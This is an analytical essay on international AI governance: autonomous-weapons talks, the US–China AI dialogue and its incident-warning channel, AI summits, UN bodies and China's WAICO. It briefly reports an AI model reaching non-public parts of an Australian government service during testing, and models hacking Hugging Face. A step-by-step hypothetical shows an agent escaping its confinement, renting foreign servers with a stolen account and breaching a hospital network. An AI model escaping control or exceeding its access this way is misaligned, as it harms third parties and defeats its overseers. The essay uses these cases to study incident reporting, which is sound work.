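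On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, the convention's 128 parties agreed to start drafting an international instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the parties settled on "elaborate" because some countries objected to "negotiate". About 100 countries had wanted binding rules. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents, and the final text leaves open whether the rules will be binding. Campaigners quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blamed Russia and the United States.

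None of these reports lists China among the opponents. China must at least have accepted the decision, since any party could have blocked it. That is weak evidence of enthusiasm, because a government that wants to go slowly needn't object when Russia already is. The next two years will be a better test. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, said the drafters should work out which weapons the law can forbid and which it can only regulate. China already favours that structure, so the argument will be about which weapons belong in each group. If China still insists on banning only weapons that have all five traits, the treaty will ban almost nothing. China's response to a proposal to ban any weapon that nobody can stop, whatever its other traits, would show whether it is willing to change its position.

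### Are promises worth having if nobody can check them?

Sceptics object that an outsider can't see whether a human approved a strike. The same drone can wait for an order or act alone, depending on its software, and a government could change the setting on the first day of a war. Governments have broken such promises before. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectors.

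Supporters can answer that a promise still sets expectations and requires little of each side. It gives Chinese and American officers a reason to design systems that include a human decision, and it lets each government ask specifically who approved an action after an incident. A promise may also help if each side would automate only because it expects the other to. The United States and the Soviet Union had some success with an agreement on incidents at sea, also from 1972, which had no inspectors either. Their navies met every year to go through complaints, and dangerous encounters became less common. However, violations at sea were easier to detect, because a captain can see when another ship comes too close, while the target of a missile can't see whether a person or a machine decided to fire it.

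This reply works best for nuclear weapons. No leader wants software to start a nuclear war, least of all the head of a party that insists on commanding the army itself. Xi therefore gives up almost nothing by keeping the Lima promise, so the promise is weak evidence that China would accept a limit it didn't already want.

Requiring human control of conventional weapons could be a much greater military disadvantage. In a war over Taiwan, both sides would try to jam each other's communications, and drones that had to wait for a human order might be useless. A promise covering such weapons would restrain both armed forces when they most wanted to break it. This is a reason to doubt that they would keep it, and may also be why Bessent's account is limited mostly to "major" action.

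Asking Beijing to put the Shenzhen understanding in writing would still be worthwhile. If China agreed, its officers would have a text to follow and American officials would have one to cite. If it refused, that would suggest Bessent had overstated the agreement. The main danger is that one side treats the promise as proof that the other will comply and relaxes its own precautions, so neither should plan its defences on that assumption.

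## The US–China dialogue and the incident channel

The United States and China have a very short written agreement on civilian AI. In September 2026 they promised to hold talks about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a line for warning each other of AI incidents. Each government announced this in three sentences. They have not published rules for how the line will work.

### One round in Geneva

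Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but no second round followed.

Officials from the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, and the head of the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese one. Both governments called the meeting constructive, but the US said it had also raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and China said it had taken a stern position on American restrictions on its AI industry.

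Neither government explained why the talks stopped, but the two accounts suggest a partial explanation. China wanted to discuss technology controls, which American officials had said beforehand they would not negotiate. The delegations also left without a shared task that would have required another meeting. Donald Trump then took office in January 2025 with other priorities.

### From Beijing to New York

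AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Trump spoke of progress on AI as well as on trade, aviation and agriculture, according to The Pioneer's *Donald Trump claims fantastic trade deals with China during Beijing talks* (2026). The two presidents also agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China*, 2026), a phrase from nuclear diplomacy. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the summit with giving AI a more pragmatic place in talks between the two countries. DigiChina's specialist forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, was more cautious in its introduction, which referred to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for dialogue.

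The visit took place amid considerable distrust. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" theft of American AI. Two days before Trump landed, prosecutors unsealed charges against a California mayor for acting as an illegal Chinese agent.

The first talks came on 20 September in New York, three days before Xi arrived for a state visit. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, opposite Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. They met mainly to discuss trade, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in a single sentence at the end. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and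 China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

China's commerce ministry called this the "first dialogue" on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It meant the first under the two countries' trade consultations, so the description is consistent with the earlier meeting in Geneva.

Putting trade negotiators in charge has some advantages. He Lifeng is far more senior than the official China sent to Geneva, and his team was already on its eighth round of trade talks with the Americans, so the two governments now have a forum for AI that meets often. But trade negotiators aren't experts on software that escapes human control. They may also be tempted to exchange progress on AI for tariff cuts or chips, and a breakdown over trade could end the AI talks too.

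### Two versions of the Washington agreement

The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September, and the Chinese government followed on the 26th. The table compares the wording in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both accounts, and in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

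| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Warning line | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

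The two texts match closely, unlike the accounts of most meetings between the two presidents. They differ mainly in the name used for AI. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

The new name is mostly branding, but it could affect what the agreement covers. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the White House applied the name to the "emerging technologies" in the arrangement. If American officials take that to mean only the most advanced systems, a hacking campaign that runs on a cheap open model might not count as an SI incident, even though it would clearly be an AI incident.

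Neither text mentions tests, safeguards or limits. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China's position was the same, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Hours later Xi, standing next to him, said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The headline of *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) also describes Xi as urging safeguards and Trump as resisting curbs.

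According to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), a reporter asked China's foreign ministry on 28 September whether the dialogue marked a shift towards the American model of governance and whether it was enough for the world. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel and that China would also keep talking to the United States. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Guo calls the dialogue integral to the wider relationship. However, Beijing has often suspended military talks when that relationship worsened, and it could treat AI talks the same way.

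### Was there a November round?

Bessent set out American expectations for the November talks in a speech in New York on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which cites Reuters. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and said they had agreed on a direct line for serious incidents. He also warned Americans to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

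China's official statements were vaguer, but *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by the state broadcaster's commentary account Yuyuan Tantian, draws on people involved in the Chinese negotiations. It lists three subjects: how to classify and grade AI risks, what the two governments must report to each other, and how to give China and other countries a fuller part in the discussion. Only the second clearly matches Bessent's list. Pre-release testing, which would do the most to prevent an accident, appears only on Bessent's list.

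It is unclear whether the round took place. On 17 November EconoTimes noted that the governments had not announced a date. A week later, a photo caption in Caixin still said the next dialogue was scheduled for November. No public report of a separate round seems to have appeared by early December. Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count their officials' discussions there as the round. But Xinhua's account of that meeting doesn't mention a round of AI talks. Most likely the presidents discussed AI, and the officials either missed their deadline or met without announcing it.

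The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, and the rules for the incident channel would fit into it. Neither government seems to have published an AI agenda for Miami.

### Where the "minimum guardrails" came from

After the Shenzhen meeting, several headlines announced that the two presidents had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces the phrase to an NBC interview with Trump. Trump said that both leaders had a strong interest in SI and that it was good to have at least minimum guardrails. He added that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant.

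No official text seems to contain the phrase. Xinhua reported that Trump suggested cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence", but it did not mention guardrails. The White House's *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026) publicises another television interview, with Fox News, and is not a document agreed by the two governments.

Trump's remarks are also poor evidence of what China wants. In September he said China, like him, wanted to leave AI alone. In November he said both leaders saw the value of some guardrails. On the same day, according to BigGo Finance, he said he opposed strong regulation of SI and wouldn't allow it. The reports of an agreement rest only on his account of a conversation, and he didn't define the main term.

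### What the incident channel lacks

Berkowitz notes that some people compare the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also cites the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example. But according to EconoTimes, LaRoche warns that the United States and China share no criteria for when an AI incident deserves a warning and no understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

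| Question | What officials have said | What is still undecided in public |
|---|---|---|
| What is an incident? | A serious one involving a country's own models | How serious; whether near misses, crimes and copies of open-weight models count |
| Who sends the warning? | Either government | Which agency, and how it learns of the incident |
| Who receives it? | The other government | Which office, and whether it has staff at night |
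| How quickly? | Promptly | Any deadline |
| What does it contain? | Nothing specific | The minimum facts, and what a government may hold back |
| What happens next? | Nothing | Whether the sender must help, answer questions or report again |
| What if a government stays silent? | Nothing official | Any penalty |

The Chinese negotiators seem to have thought about this in some detail. Yuyuan Tantian, a state media account, says the two sides must first agree on what a major risk is and which model behaviour counts as serious loss of control. It says they should then settle which incidents to report, how soon and with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. It argues that without reports, nobody can collect the cases needed to learn how the risks develop. This goes further than anything Bessent has described, but the account's sources are unnamed and their statements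 don't commit China to it.

The definition would be easier if it depended on harm instead of technology, because officials wouldn't first have to agree on what superintelligence is. In 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to warn others of a nuclear accident if radiation that matters for their safety has crossed or may cross a border. An equivalent rule for AI could cover any system that has broken, or probably will break, into foreign computers without its operator's permission.

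Open-weight models make it harder to decide who should send the warning. Bessent spoke of each side reporting incidents that involve "its" models. If a criminal in Brazil modified Moonshot's Kimi K3 and lost control of it, the model would be Chinese, but neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government would necessarily know about the incident. The rule would work better if whichever government learned of an incident first had to report it.

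A government can't pass on what its companies haven't told it, so the channel also depends on domestic reporting. China's 2025 cybersecurity rules give most network operators up to four hours to report a serious incident to the authorities. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets a deadline of 15 days for reporting a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A warning that reaches Beijing after two weeks would be nearly useless. California can't make a treaty with China, but it could shorten the 15-day deadline. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation might be slow and that the state could build trust and a framework first.

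### Why a government might stay silent

The other side would learn from a warning that a laboratory had lost control of a system, and perhaps what an unreleased model can do. As with warnings about hackers, the message might also expose an unfixed software flaw or the sender's own spying. If the system belonged to an intelligence agency, the government would probably say nothing.

A rough calculation shows which incidents would go unreported. Suppose that sending a warning costs a government 10 units in secrets and embarrassment, and that staying silent costs it 50 if the other side traces the incident back. Silence then has an expected cost of 50*p*, where *p* is the chance of being traced. The government should warn when

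50*p* > 10

or when *p* is above 20 percent. An agent that is already causing trouble in foreign networks will often pass that test. A near miss that engineers contained in the laboratory almost never will, although near misses are the best source of lessons about the next accident.

The numbers are invented, but two ways to improve the channel seem to follow from them. A short standard form requiring few details would make warnings less burdensome. If it halved the burden to 5, the government should warn whenever *p* was above 10 percent. An agreed penalty for silence, which the Chinese side seems to favour, would make the consequences of being caught worse.

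### An escaped agent

This kind of incident has already happened. In June 2026, during internal training and testing, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. However, Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack.

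Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased hacking agent on a Friday night. The agent finds a flaw in the software that confines it, uses a stolen account to rent servers abroad, and by morning has broken into a hospital network in Guangzhou.

1. The company notices strange traffic and needs a few hours to find out where it went. It must also find out what escaped. If the agent still depends on a model on the company's servers, engineers can cut it off. If it has copied the model's weights to the rented servers, they can't.
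2. The company tells the US government. Nobody has said publicly which agency should take the call, so its lawyers may spend the morning deciding.
3. Officials decide whether to warn China. Doctors in Guangzhou have lost access to their records but nobody has died, and there is no agreed threshold to say if that is serious. An intelligence agency objects to revealing the flaw.
4. The warning goes to Beijing. If it goes to the trade negotiators who agreed to the channel, someone there has to find the right people at the internet regulator or the Ministry of State Security on a Saturday.
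5. Chinese officials decide whether to believe it. They may already have found the break-in and traced it to an American company. The minister of state security named American models as a threat in September, so an innocent explanation will meet a lot of suspicion.
6. The Chinese side asks for the agent's logs, or for the model itself. The Americans refuse to hand over the model, and no rule says what they owe instead.

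Timing matters most at the fifth step. A warning sent before China has complained is much easier to believe than one sent afterwards. The warning should contain something Chinese engineers can check at once, such as the addresses of the rented servers. If the addresses match their own records, they can block the agent and have some reason to trust the rest of the message, though a match doesn't prove that the escape was an accident.

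Good rules would remove most of the delay at steps two to four, but they wouldn't stop the agent. Defenders would still need tools. OpenAI's models hacked the sharing platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and Hugging Face's chief executive says the safeguards on closed American models prevented his staff from using those models in their defence. They used an open-source Chinese model instead.

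### Are the talks worth having?

The best argument for the talks is that officials who know each other handle surprises better. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contact and crisis mechanisms could make stability more durable than friendship between two leaders could (ABC News). The AI talks now depend heavily on that friendship, which may not survive the next dispute over Taiwan or trade.

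The talks can also show each side what worries the other, a benefit Jeannette Chu stressed. For example, detailed Chinese questions about how American laboratories detect self-copying would suggest real concern. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even these. Such exchanges would at least give the officials a shared task, which the Geneva talks did not.

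Sceptics argue that two years of summits have produced no commitment to slow down, test or limit anything. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that his company had slowed its AI development before and would again. Neither the US nor China has promised as much. According to The Straits Times, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His government announced tighter limits on China's access to AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

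A government can also use the dialogue to look responsible without changing anything at home, and both governments have reasons to do so. Xi's language about human control fits China's wish to appear as the responsible power, and Bessent's speech let the administration describe itself as managing risk while Trump opposed new rules.

The sceptics are right about the dialogue so far, but the incident channel deserves more credit. Neither country has to slow down to use it, so even a president who rejects guardrails can support it. It also helps with a danger that already exists. A modest but useful sign of progress would be for each government to name an office that answers at any hour and send the other a test message. If that hasn't happened by mid-2027, the September agreement will look much like the Geneva talks.

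### What it can do for other countries

A bilateral channel leaves out most of the countries that an escaped agent could reach. If the agent in the example had also entered computers at a bank in Singapore or a ministry in Brazil, neither the United States nor China would have promised to tell the Singaporean or Brazilian government. The two governments in the channel might even prefer to settle an embarrassing incident privately.

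The channel could still provide parts of a wider system. The United States and China, which build nearly all the leading models, would have to agree on what an incident is, how to grade it and what a warning should contain. Other countries could use the same format for their warnings, and a shared office could pass them on, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear accidents. It would be far easier to get other countries to adopt a definition that Washington and Beijing both accept than one that either had rejected.

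According to Roytburg, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Security Council that governments should begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then find ways to verify each other's promises, and then build a global alert system. The United States and China have started with the alerts, which is understandable because a warning requires less trust than an inspection. But an alert comes after something has gone wrong. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. They could set an example there, but they can't decide it for Europe, India or anyone else, and other governments may not accept safety rules that the two leading AI powers wrote without them.

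## China in AI summits, the United Nations and its own AI organisation

China presents itself as an ally of the many governments that don't want the United States and China to set the rules for AI between themselves. It argues that every state should have a say, and it has taken part in each of the major AI summits since 2023. At those summits, it has mostly accepted general statements but not specific ones. It is also not a member of some of the groups that do the detailed technical work.

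### Four summits

Britain began the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China despite objections from some British politicians.

| Summit | What China did | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed the main declaration; was not in the smaller group that backed government testing of new models | Signed the declaration and backed the testing |
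| Seoul, May 2024 | Took part in the ministers' session but did not sign their statement | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Signed | Refused, as did Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed a voluntary declaration | Endorsed it too |

The Bletchley declaration, which China signed, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but imposed no obligations. In Seoul, ministers promised to work on thresholds for severe risk, and China did not sign their statement. At the summits on military AI, China endorsed a general call to action in 2023 but declined a detailed blueprint in 2024. These few cases suggest that China is more willing to endorse general statements than specific commitments.

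China signed the Paris summit's statement, but this is weaker evidence of its commitment to safety than it seems, because the statement concerned "inclusive and sustainable" AI and contained little about extreme dangers. The American refusal to sign is more revealing of a country's position on safety. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) recounts how Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the American priority was to win the AI race and treated safety concerns as a hindrance. At the New Delhi summit a year later, the American delegation promoted the "American AI stack", from chips upwards.

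At the Seoul summit, developers including Zhipu also promised that, before the Paris summit, they would publish frameworks setting out when a model would be too dangerous. In 2025 AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had done so, though it described compliance as patchy everywhere. Zhipu's staff helped write a framework for open-weight models in November 2026, 21 months after the deadline, but it is an industry framework rather than a company policy.

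The most useful product of the Bletchley summit may be the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on AI risks led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. China nominated an expert to its advisory panel and backed the second edition, published in February 2026, which the United States did not back. The report is easy to back because it makes no policy recommendations, but Chinese officials can cite its chapters on biological weapons and loss of control without appearing to rely on a foreign government's claims.

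### China at the United Nations

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI, both by consensus. The United States sponsored the first, in March, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. China sponsored the second, in July, on helping poorer countries build their own AI. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution. Basu notes that the Chinese text ties AI to development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia now chair a Group of Friends on the subject, which Basu puts at 80 countries and UN entities.

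In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reviews evidence but is not allowed to tell governments what to do. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Two of the 40 experts are Chinese and two are American.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Its founding resolution excludes military AI and calls for the two co-chairs to summarise the discussion. Of the four levels of taking part, the meeting counts as talking, because governments were not there to negotiate a text and it could produce a record of their views but no commitments.

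China likes the UN partly because most of its members are developing countries, many of them China's partners. Basu's description of the UN as a body that Beijing "increasingly believes it can control" seems too strong given the record so far. China's own resolution passed with American support, and a panel of 40 has only two Chinese members. A fairer criticism is that China has put most of its effort at the UN into access to AI and has not yet proposed a specific limit on dangerous models there.

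### The network that leaves China out

Government testing institutes have an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The institutes compare methods for testing advanced models and run joint exercises. In late 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

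The reasons for China's absence from the network are partly inferred. The network grew out of a statement from the leaders' session in Seoul, which China did not attend. China also had no institute to send. It launched its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, only in February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris summit. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*, the event's well-known speakers included Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, but the association had not named a director.

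Its design is another obstacle. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that it did not seem built to test frontier models itself, so members of a testing network would gain little from admitting it. They could instead invite Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does test such models.

Distrust is another obstacle, because a rival can learn useful techniques from joint testing. According to Basu, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan contains almost nothing on diplomacy beyond countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Inviting China would be hard to reconcile with that plan.

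China is also outside the G7, which wrote a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that runs its own AI partnership. China never belonged to either, so neither made a rule to keep it out of AI policy. But to Beijing the result looks much like exclusion, because other countries write the standards and then expect China to follow them.

The Carnegie Endowment sees the Chinese association as a sign that Beijing will discuss frontier AI outside the UN, where it prefers to hold such talks. If so, the network is missing an opportunity. Its British and American members tested Kimi K3 before its release, so they can evidently work with Chinese models, but they have no regular way to discuss the results with a Chinese government body.

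### What WAICO is

China has also set up its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists its members.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|
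| Asia and Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| North, East and southern Africa | Algeria, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania |
| West and Central Africa | Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Senegal | Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
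| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By November the number of countries had risen to 38. SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the first 37 account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. That is high for population, since national figures add up to about 40 percent of the world total, and more than two fifths of those people live in China.

No close American ally in Europe or East Asia has signed, and neither has India, which hosted the 2026 summit. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* (India's World) reports that India sent mid-level officials to Shanghai and is the only founding BRICS member outside WAICO, and cites Indian concern about Chinese influence over critical technology. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (Chatham House, 2026) reports that a Chinese official said in private that Beijing wants many more members, mostly from developing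 countries.

WAICO is independent of the UN, though its agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Any state may join. A Council makes decisions and can admit observers and create working groups, while a Secretariat carries out the decisions. The state broadcaster CCTV, as relayed by Yicai, said the agreement also covers decision procedures and that members would act on the basis of sovereign equality. If that means one vote each, China has less than 3 percent of the votes. Its influence would then come from hosting the headquarters, supplying the models and probably providing most of the funding.

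In August Veronika Blablová, a researcher who contributed to CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), wrote that little was known about the organisation's funding or how it would work. The pledges China has announced are national ones. Caixin Global lists 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Arab League, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training offer is welcome but small, since each of the other 37 members would get about 27 places a year even if they took them all.

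WAICO was also not yet fully running in late 2026. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, making China the first member to do so. Blablová describes WAICO as mostly a container for what China already did with individual partners, which is about right for now.

### Does any of its work concern safety?

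Under its agreement, WAICO should guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", as translated in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). But its three announced priorities are providing training and access to technology, matching countries that need AI with those that supply it, and supporting the UN's development goals. None of them involves testing models for dangerous abilities or deciding what to do with those that fail.

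According to the CCTV report, joining will not put "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. This promise is a sensible way to attract governments that have very little AI, but it would be an odd one for a safety organisation to make.

Blablová points out that WAICO's idea of safety is partly about access. On this view, a country that lacks AI is at risk of what Xi calls a "new historical injustice", so giving it AI makes the world safer. Many members seem to agree. At the Shanghai conference, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told a panel that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning".

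Two parts of WAICO's remit could still lead to safety work. The RCC, a regional communications body to which six of WAICO's founders belong, reports in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) that one of WAICO's functions is to harmonise technical standards. At the same conference, China published a plan on AI ethics and an initiative on trust and compatibility between AI agents. A standard that lets one agent identify another is mainly useful for business, but it would also help investigators find out whose agent broke into a hospital's computer systems.

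WAICO's Council can set up a working group on safety without changing the treaty. Blablová notes that some leading Chinese models are easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones, so WAICO could do real good by encouraging its members to demand better tests. Members have some bargaining power because China wants them as customers. Setting up a working group on testing in its first year would be the clearest sign that WAICO intends to do more than distribute technology.

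### A second Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank?

Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which China set up in the mid-2010s to lend for roads, ports and power lines. They argue that Beijing created both bodies to give developing countries something they lacked, money in the bank's case and access to models in WAICO's, and did so before Washington offered an alternative.

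The comparison is good on motive but weaker on how the two bodies work.

| | AIIB | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Founding members | 57, including Britain, France, Germany and Australia | 29, none closely aligned with the West |
| What it offers | Loans, backed by $100 billion of capital | Models, training and cooperation centres |
| China's votes | Just over 26 percent | Possibly one among equals |
| Can it withhold the benefit? | Yes, by refusing a loan | Not for models already published |
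| Outside pressure for good standards | Western members, credit-rating agencies, partner banks | Little so far |

The bank's biggest decisions need 75 percent of the votes, and China can block them because it holds slightly more than 25 percent. Even so, the bank turned out more conventional than its American critics feared. It adopted environmental and social rules much like the World Bank's, and the two have financed many projects together.

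The bank's example suggests that a Chinese-led body could use standards written elsewhere, but the bank had incentives to do so that WAICO lacks. It needed a high credit rating to borrow cheaply, whereas WAICO has no lenders. European members with seats on the bank's board also pushed for safeguards, and they did not join WAICO.

Cheung and Wang observe that WAICO's benefits have already been delivered, because anyone can download China's models. They treat this as an advantage over slow development loans. It is one for the recipients, but it gives China less leverage. A bank can refuse the next loan to a government that ignores its rules, while a ministry in Lusaka can keep using Qwen whatever Zambia does at the UN. China would gain leverage if it stopped publishing its best models and shared them only with friendly countries. The draft export controls of October 2026, which offer WAICO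 members help with some restricted technology, are a small move in that direction.

### What China asks for

Since its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China has made much the same four demands of any international arrangement on AI: the UN should be at the centre, all states should have an equal say, developing countries should get help, and no group of countries should write rules that exclude others.

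There are safety arguments for universal membership, for giving governments a part in writing the rules, and for helping poor countries. People can run open-weight models in any country, so a regime that includes every country leaves fewer places for a reckless developer to move to. Governments are also more likely to enforce rules they helped write. Help for poor countries can include tools to defend hospitals and training for people who test models. This can also protect other countries, because a ministry can only warn them about an AI-assisted break-in if it can detect one.

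If AI were governed through the UN, nearly 200 governments would have a say over an industry that two of them dominate. Such negotiations take years, while AI models change within months. Equal votes could also weaken a safety rule, because countries that depend on free Chinese models would have good reason to vote against limits on publishing them. They would bear some of the risk too, but a disaster is hypothetical, and they can already see the benefits of cheap access.

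Giving developing countries the weights of powerful models helps them but conflicts with safety, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. As a compromise, developers could publish the weights of ordinary models and offer poorer countries the strongest ones as a hosted service at low prices, which would let developers block anyone who misused them. Recipients might object to depending on a company in Hangzhou or San Francisco that could cut them off, and China's own arguments for open weights would support that objection.

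The objection to blocs causes a different problem, since sensitive work often has to begin in a small group. Few governments would share the details of an unfixed software flaw with 192 others. China accepts small groups when they suit its interests, as with its bilateral incident channel with the United States. It can fairly demand that a small group publish its general standards and let others join once they meet the conditions.

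China also insists that each country control how it uses AI, a principle that SESEC traces to the 2023 initiative. This principle is compatible with common standards that each government enforces on its own companies, but much less so with foreign inspectors.

### Washington's refusal and London's proposal

At the meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi called for coordination against security risks when he met Trump there, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The contrast makes China look good, but it also makes Chinese intentions harder to judge, because a government can safely praise global rules when it knows that its main rival will block them. China has not had to decide whether it would accept a rule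 that delayed DeepSeek's next model, and it will not have to while American policy stays the same.

Trump objects to regulation, but he agreed to the incident channel, so he may tolerate arrangements for sharing warnings or information that don't restrict anyone. A UN body with power over companies is out of the question while he is president.

Eleven days later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

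The G20 is a promising place to discuss human control, beneficial use, disclosure and independent checks. Its members include the United States, China and India, as well as WAICO members Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa, so China has no reason to call it a Western bloc. The first two subjects should be easy for China, because Xi already talks about human control and China's whole programme at the UN is about beneficial use. On disclosure, China would have to do with about 20 governments what it has agreed in principle to do with one. Independent checks would be new for China if foreigners carried them out, and the United States may like them even less than China does.

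The G20 normally works by consensus, which gives Trump a veto over anything resembling regulation. Britain could end up with a text so mild that everyone signs it, as in New Delhi. It could also ask companies to sign separately, as in Seoul, where Zhipu made promises that China's government did not. The lesson of Seoul is that Britain should set a deadline and publish a list of signatories that miss it.

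### Influence, and whether it matters

Critics say China uses these forums to spread its own way of governing. Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19, another contributor to CEIAS, argues that institutions shape what counts as good practice by training officials, setting standards and bringing governments together year after year, and that WAICO doesn't need to replace other bodies to do this. Its members could learn to regard state control of information as normal and then argue for it elsewhere. Basu similarly expects China to use WAICO to agree on positions before UN meetings. WAICO's members have 38 votes in the General Assembly, about a fifth of the total.

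The usual reply is that every power does this. Basu, who is critical of China's aims, says China seeks to spread its approach "like any leading power", and that the United States built the rules of the early internet around its own values and companies. American officials now say openly that they want the world to use American chips and models. India's World concludes that both countries use cooperation for geopolitical ends and differ mainly in method, with the United States favouring trusted partners and China favouring wide membership.

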